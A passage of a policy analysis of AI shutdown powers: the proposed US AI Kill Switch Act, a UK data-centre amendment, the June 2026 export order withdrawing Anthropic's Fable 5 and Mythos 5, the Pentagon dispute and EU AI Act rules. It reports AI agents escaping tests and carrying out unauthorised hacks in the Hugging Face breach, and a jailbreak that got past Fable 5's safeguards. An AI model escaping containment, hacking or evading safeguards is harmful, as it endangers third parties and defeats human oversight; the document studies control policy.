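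A clause on minor errors weakens the fines further. Under the draft, a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this could excuse a company whose switch failed during an emergency, provided it repaired the switch in that time. Thirty days of the maximum fine would otherwise come to $600 million. The clause is reasonable for a late form or a faulty log, and lawmakers could keep it for such cases while excluding emergency orders.

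### The two incidents the sponsors cite

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, states that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents". The incidents are the Hugging Face breach and the June withdrawal of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under an export law. The claim is doubtful for both incidents.

The posted draft of the bill predates both Hugging Face's disclosure of the breach on July 16 and OpenAI's on July 21 (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026), so the sponsors did not write it in response to the breach. The breach could still support the case for a shutdown power, but the timing helps explain why the bill fits it poorly. The bill counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", which may exclude the breach, depending on how a court reads the phrase.

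OpenAI's best argument rests on the draft's definitions. The draft defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real conditions and uses adversarial methods to find flaws. It also excludes "other" structured testing, which it does not define. On OpenAI's reading, this second category would include a test in which the controls had failed.

The government could reply by pointing to the exclusion's purpose, which is presumably to let developers provoke bad behaviour safely without having to report each instance. Extending the exclusion to escapes would defeat that purpose, because it would protect a developer that had failed to contain its test. A court could accept either reading. Adding a sentence that ends the exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside the test environment would remove the doubt.

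The bill also might not have covered the model that most of the agents used in the breach. Lieu's office attributed the breach to GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the agents used OpenAI's unreleased research model, which had no customers or revenue. If the bill applies to each model separately, it would not have covered the research model. If it applies to all of a qualifying company's expensive systems, it would have covered the research model only if developing it had used more than $100 million of computing power. Broadband Breakfast takes the narrower view that covered systems are those offered to third parties.

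An order would also have come late, because nobody outside OpenAI could have known which company to send it to until OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack and begun stopping them itself. The government could have helped most after that, by checking that every version was off.

The problem in June was a weak safeguard rather than a model acting on its own. A safeguard that users might bypass is not a covered incident, because nothing has happened yet. If someone had bypassed it and caused $100 million in damage, the Secretary could have called the model's conduct unintended and issued an order. Until then, the bill would have given officials no clear power to act, and they might well have used the export law again, which the draft does not prevent.

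Lieu continued to rely on incidents of this kind. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cited unauthorised hacks by closed-weight models as a reason for urgency. A week later, Lieu began his case for a kill switch in *AI is already too powerful* (2026) with the Hugging Face breach. The hacks that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed by then all began in tests, so each would raise the same dispute about the exclusion. These hacks are good evidence that companies need a working switch, but they also show that the government's part of the bill needs redrafting.

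### Suspending users at the Secretary's request

The third required capability includes a power that has little to do with runaway models. A company must be able to suspend any account, user or pattern of use that it "or the Secretary" identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident or of "a violation of law or the terms of service".

Most large services can already block accounts, but an emergency order may include any of the four capabilities, so the Secretary could order a company to suspend users over the company's own terms of service. Companies write these private contracts broadly and enforce them selectively. The Secretary could invoke a rule that the company had chosen not to apply, and would need to find only a risk that the user would break it.

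The Secretary can use this power only after a covered incident has occurred, and the suspension must be proportionate to the incident. Cutting off an account that had directed a model to attack a hospital would plainly meet both conditions. But because concealment counts as an incident even when it does no harm, an administration looking for a pretext might soon find one. Only the company, not a suspended journalist or campaign group, can ask for reconsideration or use the bill's route to the appeals court. Limiting the Secretary's choice to users connected with the incident would preserve the useful part of the clause.

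### Where the graduated response comes from

The bill's long title for the new legal section refers to a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". The phrase almost certainly comes from *Deployment Corrections*, the catalogue of shutdown measures by O'Brien and colleagues, although the bill cites no source. The bill's list of measures largely matches theirs and adds transferring dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

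The catalogue was for developers, who would choose among the measures. The bill lets the government choose too, which makes it more important that the milder measures work. If only a full shutdown were reliable, the Secretary would have to order one even when a milder measure would be enough, or do nothing.

Lieu's office says that the bill would "authorize and establish" the graduated framework, but the draft only tells the Secretary to consider requiring one when writing the rules. The Secretary could decide against it and require only the four basic capabilities. Orders would still have to be proportionate, but companies might not have built the means to slow a system or disable one of its abilities. Making the framework mandatory would take little extra work for developers of hosted models, since they already limit rates and filter outputs.

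### The cost of a wrong decision

Whoever makes the decision will usually be unsure how dangerous the model is. A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. Let *p* be the probability that the model will cause a serious loss if it keeps running, *L* the size of that loss, *r* the share of it that a shutdown would avert, and *D* the cost of the shutdown. On these terms alone, ordering a shutdown is worthwhile if

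*p* × *L* × *r* > *D*.

Suppose the possible loss is $100 billion, a shutdown would avert half of it, and stopping the model would cost $200 million. The expected benefit is *p* × $50 billion, which exceeds the cost when *p* is above 0.4 percent. The table changes one of these invented figures at a time.

| Case | *L* | *r* | *D* | Shut down if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $100 billion | 0.5 | $200 million | 0.4% |
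| Ten times more disruption | $100 billion | 0.5 | $2 billion | 4% |
| Most copies are beyond reach | $100 billion | 0.05 | $200 million | 4% |
| Smaller possible loss | $1 billion | 0.5 | $200 million | 40% |
| Future loss equal to the bill's damage threshold | $100 million | 0.5 | $200 million | Never |

In the last case, the shutdown would do more harm than it could prevent, even if the danger were certain. Damage that has already occurred doesn't count, because stopping the model can't undo it. An incident that has cost $100 million justifies an order only if it is evidence of further damage to come.

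The starting example implies many false alarms. At a probability of exactly 0.4 percent, an official who ordered 250 shutdowns in similar situations would, on average, avert the loss once. Together, the 250 orders would cost $50 billion, the same as the loss they averted. A government could be acting sensibly and still look foolish 249 times, and few governments would survive that. In the first hours of an incident, nobody could reliably tell a probability of 0.4 percent from one of 0.04 percent.

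Milder measures ease the problem. Suppose that slowing the model would avert a fifth of the same $100 billion loss and cost $10 million. Slowing it is then worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 0.05 percent. A full shutdown would avert an additional 30 percent of the loss for another $190 million, so it is better only above about 0.63 percent. Between those probabilities, slowing the model is best. This is the economic case for a graduated response, and for starting with a mild measure when more evidence will arrive soon.

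The people who decide do not bear all these costs. A developer that would pay 1 percent of the $100 billion loss and half the cost of the shutdown would gain from stopping only if the probability of disaster were above 20 percent, fifty times the level at which stopping benefits society as a whole. An official would have an incentive to order a shutdown too readily, because the department would pay none of the cost but voters would blame it for a disaster it had failed to prevent. These incentives are equally strong arguments for giving someone other than the developer the power to act and for making that person justify the order soon afterwards.

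### Hospitals, infrastructure and dependent firms

The $200 million figure is probably too low for a leading model. It equals about a day and a half of Anthropic's spring 2026 revenue, before counting customers' losses. A week without Claude would cost Anthropic alone roughly $890 million in revenue, which would raise the threshold in the starting example to about 1.8 percent. Revenue is only a rough measure of what the public would lose, and it leaves out deaths.

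In September, while opposing a separate kill-switch bill, Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would not require this, because no medical practice comes near its revenue threshold. But the software might stop working if the model behind it were shut down, and doctors might not find out until it stopped.

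The harm from a shutdown would depend on how easily people could take over the model's work. A hospital that uses a model to draft letters could go back to typing them, but one that had cut the staff who sorted urgent messages could not rehire them immediately. An electricity company might need a controlled handover, because cutting off an agent mid-task could itself cause the failure the order was meant to prevent.

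An earlier version of the same model is the easiest substitute, and the bill is right to mention it. It works if the fault is confined to the new version. After the Hugging Face breach, however, OpenAI also shut down models related to the research model. Switching to another developer avoids a shared fault, but if thousands of firms switched at once, that developer might not have the computing capacity to serve them. Firms would also need to test the replacement beforehand.

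O'Brien and colleagues suggested an exemption for emergency services. This makes sense when the danger comes from malicious users, because hospitals and fire services are unlikely to be among them. It makes less sense when the model itself is misbehaving, because the exempt users would still be relying on the model that prompted the order.

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the bill raises concerns about business continuity. The draft does little to address them. It tells the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but not when issuing an order. An order must be proportionate to the incident, but the draft does not mention the harm a shutdown would cause anyone who depends on the model, so the Secretary may leave *D* out of the calculation. Requiring a short written assessment of that harm would help,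 with an exception for when minutes matter. The bill places no duties on customers, so health and energy regulators could also require the organisations they supervise to keep a tested fallback.

### The UK amendments

Sobel has proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which would bring data centres under Britain's cybersecurity regulations. UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* contains the text, numbered NC12. The amendment would allow regulations giving a minister the power to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of the AI systems it runs, in an emergency. The power would not exist until a minister made those regulations. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones has proposed an amendment that also targets data centres.

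The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things: that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a "catastrophic risk". Such a risk must carry a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and widespread harm to life. This is a much higher bar than the American bill sets in its clauses on concealment and loss of control. The "reasonable likelihood" requirement would also probably rule out an order when the probability of such harm was 0.4 percent, even if the calculation favoured one.

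In other respects the British text is broader. It has no threshold for training cost or revenue, so it could cover a cheap but dangerous model. It applies whether the AI system acted by itself or under human direction, so it would cover criminals who exploited a weak safeguard, once they had compromised a network. It has no exclusion for tests. But it requires the system to be available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services, so an unreleased research model like OpenAI's would fall outside this definition too.

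Ordering a data centre to shut down is useful when a developer refuses to act, cannot be found or has lost control of a copy on rented machines. The operator can cut the power without understanding the model. But a large site has many tenants, so closing it could also take down a bank and a hospital. Stopping only the AI system requires the operator to know which machines are running it. Neither option would stop a model serving British users from machines in another country, where the minister could not in practice enforce an order.

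Sobel's amendment is better than the AI Kill Switch Act on preparation and follow-up. Regulations would have to require secure communication channels, regular emergency exercises and a review before a data centre could reopen. The exercises would reveal problems such as a broken switch or a hospital with no fallback in time to fix them. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of an order and take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. If officials used their enforcement powers to close premises or turn off systems, the operator could apply to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or order compensation. The AI Kill Switch Act provides no compensation for a mistaken order.

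Eleven MPs had added their names to the amendment by June 3, 2026: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent. The House of Commons had not yet considered it. Cross-party support draws attention to such a proposal, but a backbench amendment rarely becomes law unless the government accepts it.

### Progress in Congress

The AI Emergency Button Act, a Senate bill from Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, would require companies selling advanced models in the United States to have a kill switch, but would let the companies, rather than the government, decide when to use it. On September 16, 2026, Kennedy tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Paul objected and proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first. Kennedy refused, arguing that another study could delay action further.

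| Proposal | Who could order a shutdown | Who would carry it out | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Secretary of Homeland Security | The company running the system | In the House Homeland Security Committee, late November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | Nobody outside the company | The developer | Blocked in the Senate, September 16, 2026 |
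| Amendment NC12 (Sobel) | A UK minister, if regulations grant the power | The data centre operator | Awaiting consideration in the Commons, June 3, 2026 |

The House bill has support from both parties, but mostly from Democrats. They made up ten of the 12 cosponsors listed by the U.S. House of Representatives by October 19. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters favoured requiring companies to have a shutdown capability. As the office describes it, the poll was about having the capability, so it gives little indication of how many voters would trust the Secretary of Homeland Security to use it.

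Public support has not produced a vote. In September, two months after the breach of Hugging Face, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators in both parties expected no AI legislation to advance. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that Congress never acted "until we have a holy heck moment".

Lieu wants the House to pass his bill before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If Congress does not enact it by then, he will have to reintroduce it. His position will be stronger in the new Congress, where Democrats will control the House and he will chair their caucus. According to *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026), he also plans to release a broader bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure by the end of the year. It would set minimum federal standards that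 states could exceed, and leave the details to agencies.

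## Shutdown under existing law: the June 2026 order against Anthropic

Six weeks before Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, a US government order under existing law led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them on June 12, 2026, and Anthropic shut off access for everyone that evening. On June 26 the department let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

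### From a phone call to a withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the public with filters meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, went to a small group of organisations that use it to find and repair flaws in important software. A source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected.

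Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier version of Mythos, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had cut off a global telecommunications firm soon after the government asked. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

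Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. Jassy raised these concerns even though Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. According to Axios, at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

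### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The order covered anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, wherever they were. That included a customer in Paris, a foreign student in Boston and many of Anthropic's engineers. It took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone. Its other models stayed available.

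Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted to block the model for Americans too, and knew the order would do so. The dispute's outcome supports that reading, since foreign users got Fable 5 back along with everyone else, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address access by foreigners.

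The method has two gaps as a way of stopping a dangerous model. Anthropic could have kept serving Americans, including American criminals, if it had been able to verify nationality. The order also did not require the company to stop running the models internally, as long as only citizens and permanent residents used them, so it would have done little about an incident like the Hugging Face breach, which began with a developer's own tests.

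### What the government knew and what Anthropic disputed

Amazon's researchers had used the jailbreak to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, described the flaws the company had seen as minor and already known, and said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

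Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model tested could also write the demonstration, including Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic was defending its own product, but outside specialists supported it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the controls.

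The government may also have had reasons that the Amazon report did not cover. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had got into Mythos. It was unclear how they had learned this, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it. Lutnick's letter gave another reason, his fear that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

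These concerns are compatible, but Anthropic could respond only to the ones it had heard about. If officials' real concern was Chinese access, showing that the jailbreak was trivial would not have changed their minds.

The government's best defence is that an official with one evening to decide could not know whether the reported gap in Fable 5's safeguards was the only one, and even a small chance of a very large loss can justify a short pause. This defence does not depend on how serious those particular flaws were. Anthropic itself had said that the hacking skills of models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release. Fable 5's safeguards were the main barrier between the public and those skills, and a trusted partner had found the gap within days. Anthropic replied that thousands of hours of testing had turned up no "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of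 abilities, but conceded that someone would probably find one eventually.

That defence weakened as the order remained in force and there was time to test the safeguards. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined both the original safeguards, whose supposed weakness had prompted the order, and the improved ones, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

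### Conflicting accounts of the warning

The two sides agree that, before sending the letter, officials asked Anthropic to act, and that the company did not do what they asked. They disagree about much of the rest.

| Point | Administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Hours of talks, beginning early on Friday | A call at 1 p.m. on Friday, with 90 minutes to take the models down |
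| Explanation | A trusted partner had found a jailbreak | A "national security threat", with no further details |
| Company's position | Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | The jailbreak was narrow and gave users nothing that other models could not |
| Reason for the order | A last resort | A misunderstanding |

The accounts conflict mainly over what happened on Friday morning. Someone familiar with Anthropic's side told Fortune that the company had no earlier sign that officials saw Fable 5 as a national security threat. A senior White House official, quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, said the order came "after begging them for hours to work with us". The South Korean news site Digital Today, citing Politico, reports that Amodei took about an hour and a quarter to come to the phone and that three calls followed.

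On either account, Anthropic had less than a day. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had given the company a choice between fixing the jailbreak and withdrawing the model. But Anthropic didn't announce a fix until June 30, after training a new filter, so on that Friday the choice amounted to a demand to withdraw the model.

### An export without a shipment

The Commerce Department regulates sales of sensitive goods and technology through the Export Administration Regulations. The department uses an "is informed" letter to tell a company that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that usually comes before a new rule. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Lawfare, 2026) that the department had previously used such letters to block sales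 of advanced chips to China.

A "deemed export" can happen without anything leaving the country. If a company in California gives controlled technology to a French engineer in the next office, the law can treat this as an export to France.

Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible and considered three things that the government might be trying to control:

- **The weights.** They fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But the weights of a hosted model stay on the developer's servers, so this reading would cover Anthropic's foreign staff and not its ordinary users. It might also lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.
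- **The answers.** Instructions for a cyberattack could count as controlled technology. That would justify a ban on all foreign use only if the model's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute.
- **Access to the running model.** Export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend it to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law fell short.

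Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, named the models themselves and not particular answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that this makes the order harder to defend. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and in 2016 the department explained that potential access is not a release. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question sees the answer but not the weights or source code.

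The government could reply that a rival can train an imitation on a model's answers, a method called distillation. The essay compares this to reconstructing source code from a compiled program, which an expert can do with enough effort. The regulations still exclude compiled programs from the deemed-export rule, and it is hard to see why the possibility of copying should matter more for a model.

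Another problem is that Lutnick applied the order to the whole world, although the rule he cited on military intelligence concerns a defined group of countries, including China and Russia. He also relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. An expert cited by Reuters said the department had never used that power before. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

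### The customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5, sued the government in federal court in Washington, D.C., on June 23. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company claimed a contractual right to the model and argued that the order went beyond the export laws. Legion asked the court to cancel the order, alleging "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

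The model had been on sale for less than four days when Anthropic withdrew it, so there is some reason to doubt a claim of existential harm. The legal argument is stronger and close to the one in the Harvard essay. But Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion filed its complaint, so there is no order in force for a judge to cancel. Legion could argue that the dispute is still live because the department may reimpose the controls. There is no sign of a ruling so far, and whether using a hosted model counts as an export remains unsettled.

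### The terms of the settlement

Commerce relaxed the order in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Four days later he lifted the controls on both models.

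In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. Because "circumstances" could mean almost anything, the restrictions could return even if Anthropic keeps its commitments.

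In its own announcement, Anthropic promised to give designated officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify them quickly of serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a voluntary industry standard.

The new filter blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passes the blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter also flags harmless coding work more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* records that some users also complained about blocked biology questions. If Anthropic's tests are right, these restrictions inconvenience its customers to prevent something that weaker models will do anyway.

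The most useful result may be a proposed scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored low on at least the first measure. Officials had no agreed scale in June. One written by developers may be too lenient, but it would at least let officials and developers argue about the same four scores.

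### The Pentagon's opposite fear

The Pentagon worried that Anthropic might stop a model the military needed, whereas most proposals for an off-switch assume that someone must be able to stop a dangerous model. Most of what is known about this dispute comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

The military had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. The terms of use banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two because it did not think Claude was safe or reliable enough for either use.

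On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with it. He signed the formal designation on March 3.

Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, set out the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* quotes a government lawyer describing the fear that the company "will manipulate the software" if it objects to what the military is doing. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them to ask for an exception to the limits. No commander would want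 to make that call during a battle, and a supplier that could shut off its software remotely would have a kind of veto over the armed forces.

But Anthropic had no such switch, and the ban on certain uses was only a term in a contract. The company said, in evidence the government did not rebut, that after delivering a model to the Pentagon or a contractor it cannot see the requests, change the model or shut it down. To update a model, Anthropic has to supply a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before using.

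A shutdown law that required developers to be able to stop every copy of a model, including copies like these, would create the power that the Pentagon feared. SB 1047 avoided this by covering only models that the developer controlled, but under that rule nobody outside the military could have stopped a military copy that misbehaved.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures in March. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation violated the law Hegseth had relied on, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary".

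By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin thought the officials' conduct undermined that claim. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after it, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

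The appeals court in Washington, D.C., reviewed the designation under the other law, the Supply Chain Security Act. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges were divided when they heard arguments in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that the military would soon need a newer model, which might be totally different from the current one.

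On September 25 the court upheld the designation two to one, with Henderson dissenting. Katsas's opinion held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility (Krumins, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority also accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November.

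Katsas's point about future models is the government's best argument. Anthropic cannot change a copy that the Pentagon already has, but it trains the next version, and tests might miss a restriction hidden in it. But the same is true of every other supplier, so this risk is a good reason for the Pentagon to test all of them closely and a weaker reason to blacklist one company after a dispute over contract terms.

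### How fast the state can already act

The models were withdrawn little more than a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent and less than five hours after Lutnick's letter arrived. The US government therefore has a quick way to stop a hosted model, and supporters of a shutdown power can no longer argue that it lacks one.

The order's doubtful legal basis did not slow Anthropic's compliance. Anthropic would have risked criminal penalties by keeping the models online while waiting for a court ruling, and it was preparing to go public. A developer with less to lose, or one based abroad, might not have complied so quickly.

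The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its own systems, while Fable 5's commercial users got no transition period. The Washington Examiner reports that the military relied heavily on Claude for targeting in Iran. The order also harmed foreign users, who had no vote on the government that issued it. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a British MP, Al Carns, as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using the model. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe concluded that others can unplug any infrastructure they control.

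### Protection or punishment?

The government published no standard for its decision, so outsiders have had to guess at its motives. Dean Ball, the policy writer who had earlier criticised SB 1047, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

There are reasons to suspect that the order was punishment. Nine days before it, the Pentagon had reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic, and Lin later ruled that the Pentagon's measures in February and March were retaliation. The government reportedly did not plan to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out.

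The evidence that the order was not meant to hurt Anthropic is at least as strong. The warning came from an investor in Anthropic, and other companies backed it up. Sacks denied any link with the Pentagon dispute. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would also have to go through the government. Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, a short time if the aim was to punish the company. OpenAI, which had no such dispute with the Pentagon, also limited its release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request. On balance, the order looks more like a hasty response to a real security worry, by people who already distrusted Anthropic, than a plan to hurt the company.

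Whether or not that judgement is right, an administration that wanted to punish a critic could have sent the same letter, and the company would have had to obey it just as quickly. It might not need to send one. Someone familiar with the episode told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House" after seeing what happened. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that developers might become less open with officials about their models. That would be a serious loss, because the government relies on developers for most of what it knows about the models.

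Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick about the missing rules in a letter dated June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had relied on, whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, what would end the restrictions, and who would decide. One of the four, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later.

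In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to write the standards. Such standards need not slow down an emergency order. Lutnick could still have sent the same letter on Friday evening if the law had required him to give Anthropic the evidence by Monday and to justify the order again after a week.

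## The European Union's powers over general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act sets out much of what was missing from the US order against Anthropic, including who may restrict a model, on what grounds, and how the developer can respond. The Act came into force in August 2024 and applies to companies that offer AI in the EU's 27 member states. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the rules on frontier models through its AI Office. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, test their models, restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, and impose fines.

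The Act requires that a person be able to stop AI systems put to sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications. Its separate rules for general-purpose models, such as GPT or Claude, are also relevant to shutdown but contain no such requirement.

### A stop button for high-risk systems

Article 14 requires the maker of a "high-risk" system to design it so that people can oversee it while it is in use. They must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Systems count as high-risk if they serve listed purposes in areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. So do some systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts.

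The stop requirement does not yet apply to any of them. It was due to take effect for the listed purposes on August 2, 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. The lawmakers said technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

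Designs that reach the market before those dates are exempt until the maker changes them significantly, and the exemption covers units sold later. In 2029, a private employer could therefore still buy a hiring tool without a stop button if the first unit went on sale before December 2027 and the design had not changed significantly since. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

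Even in full force, Article 14 would do little to stop a frontier model. A hospital could halt a triage program built on Claude, but Claude would keep serving everyone else. That is a sensible way to protect patients, because hospital staff are likely to see the program's mistakes first, but the staff would not know if an agent were escaping from a test at the developer's offices.

### What frontier developers must do

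Articles 51 to 55 of the EU's AI Act cover general-purpose models and add duties for those with "systemic risk". The European Commission describes this as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite reaching the threshold, but the Commission can reject the argument.

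The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, for example because of its abilities or its number of users. This partly answers the objection that led Newsom to veto SB 1047, that a size threshold overlooks small but dangerous models. The Act gives part of the job of identifying such models to a scientific panel of independent experts, who can send the AI Office a formal alert.

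Under Article 55, the developer of a systemic-risk model must test it, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour; assess and reduce the systemic risks from its development, sale and use; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The article does not mention an off-switch. A developer that could not stop its own model could still try to show that it had reduced the risks, but would struggle to do so.

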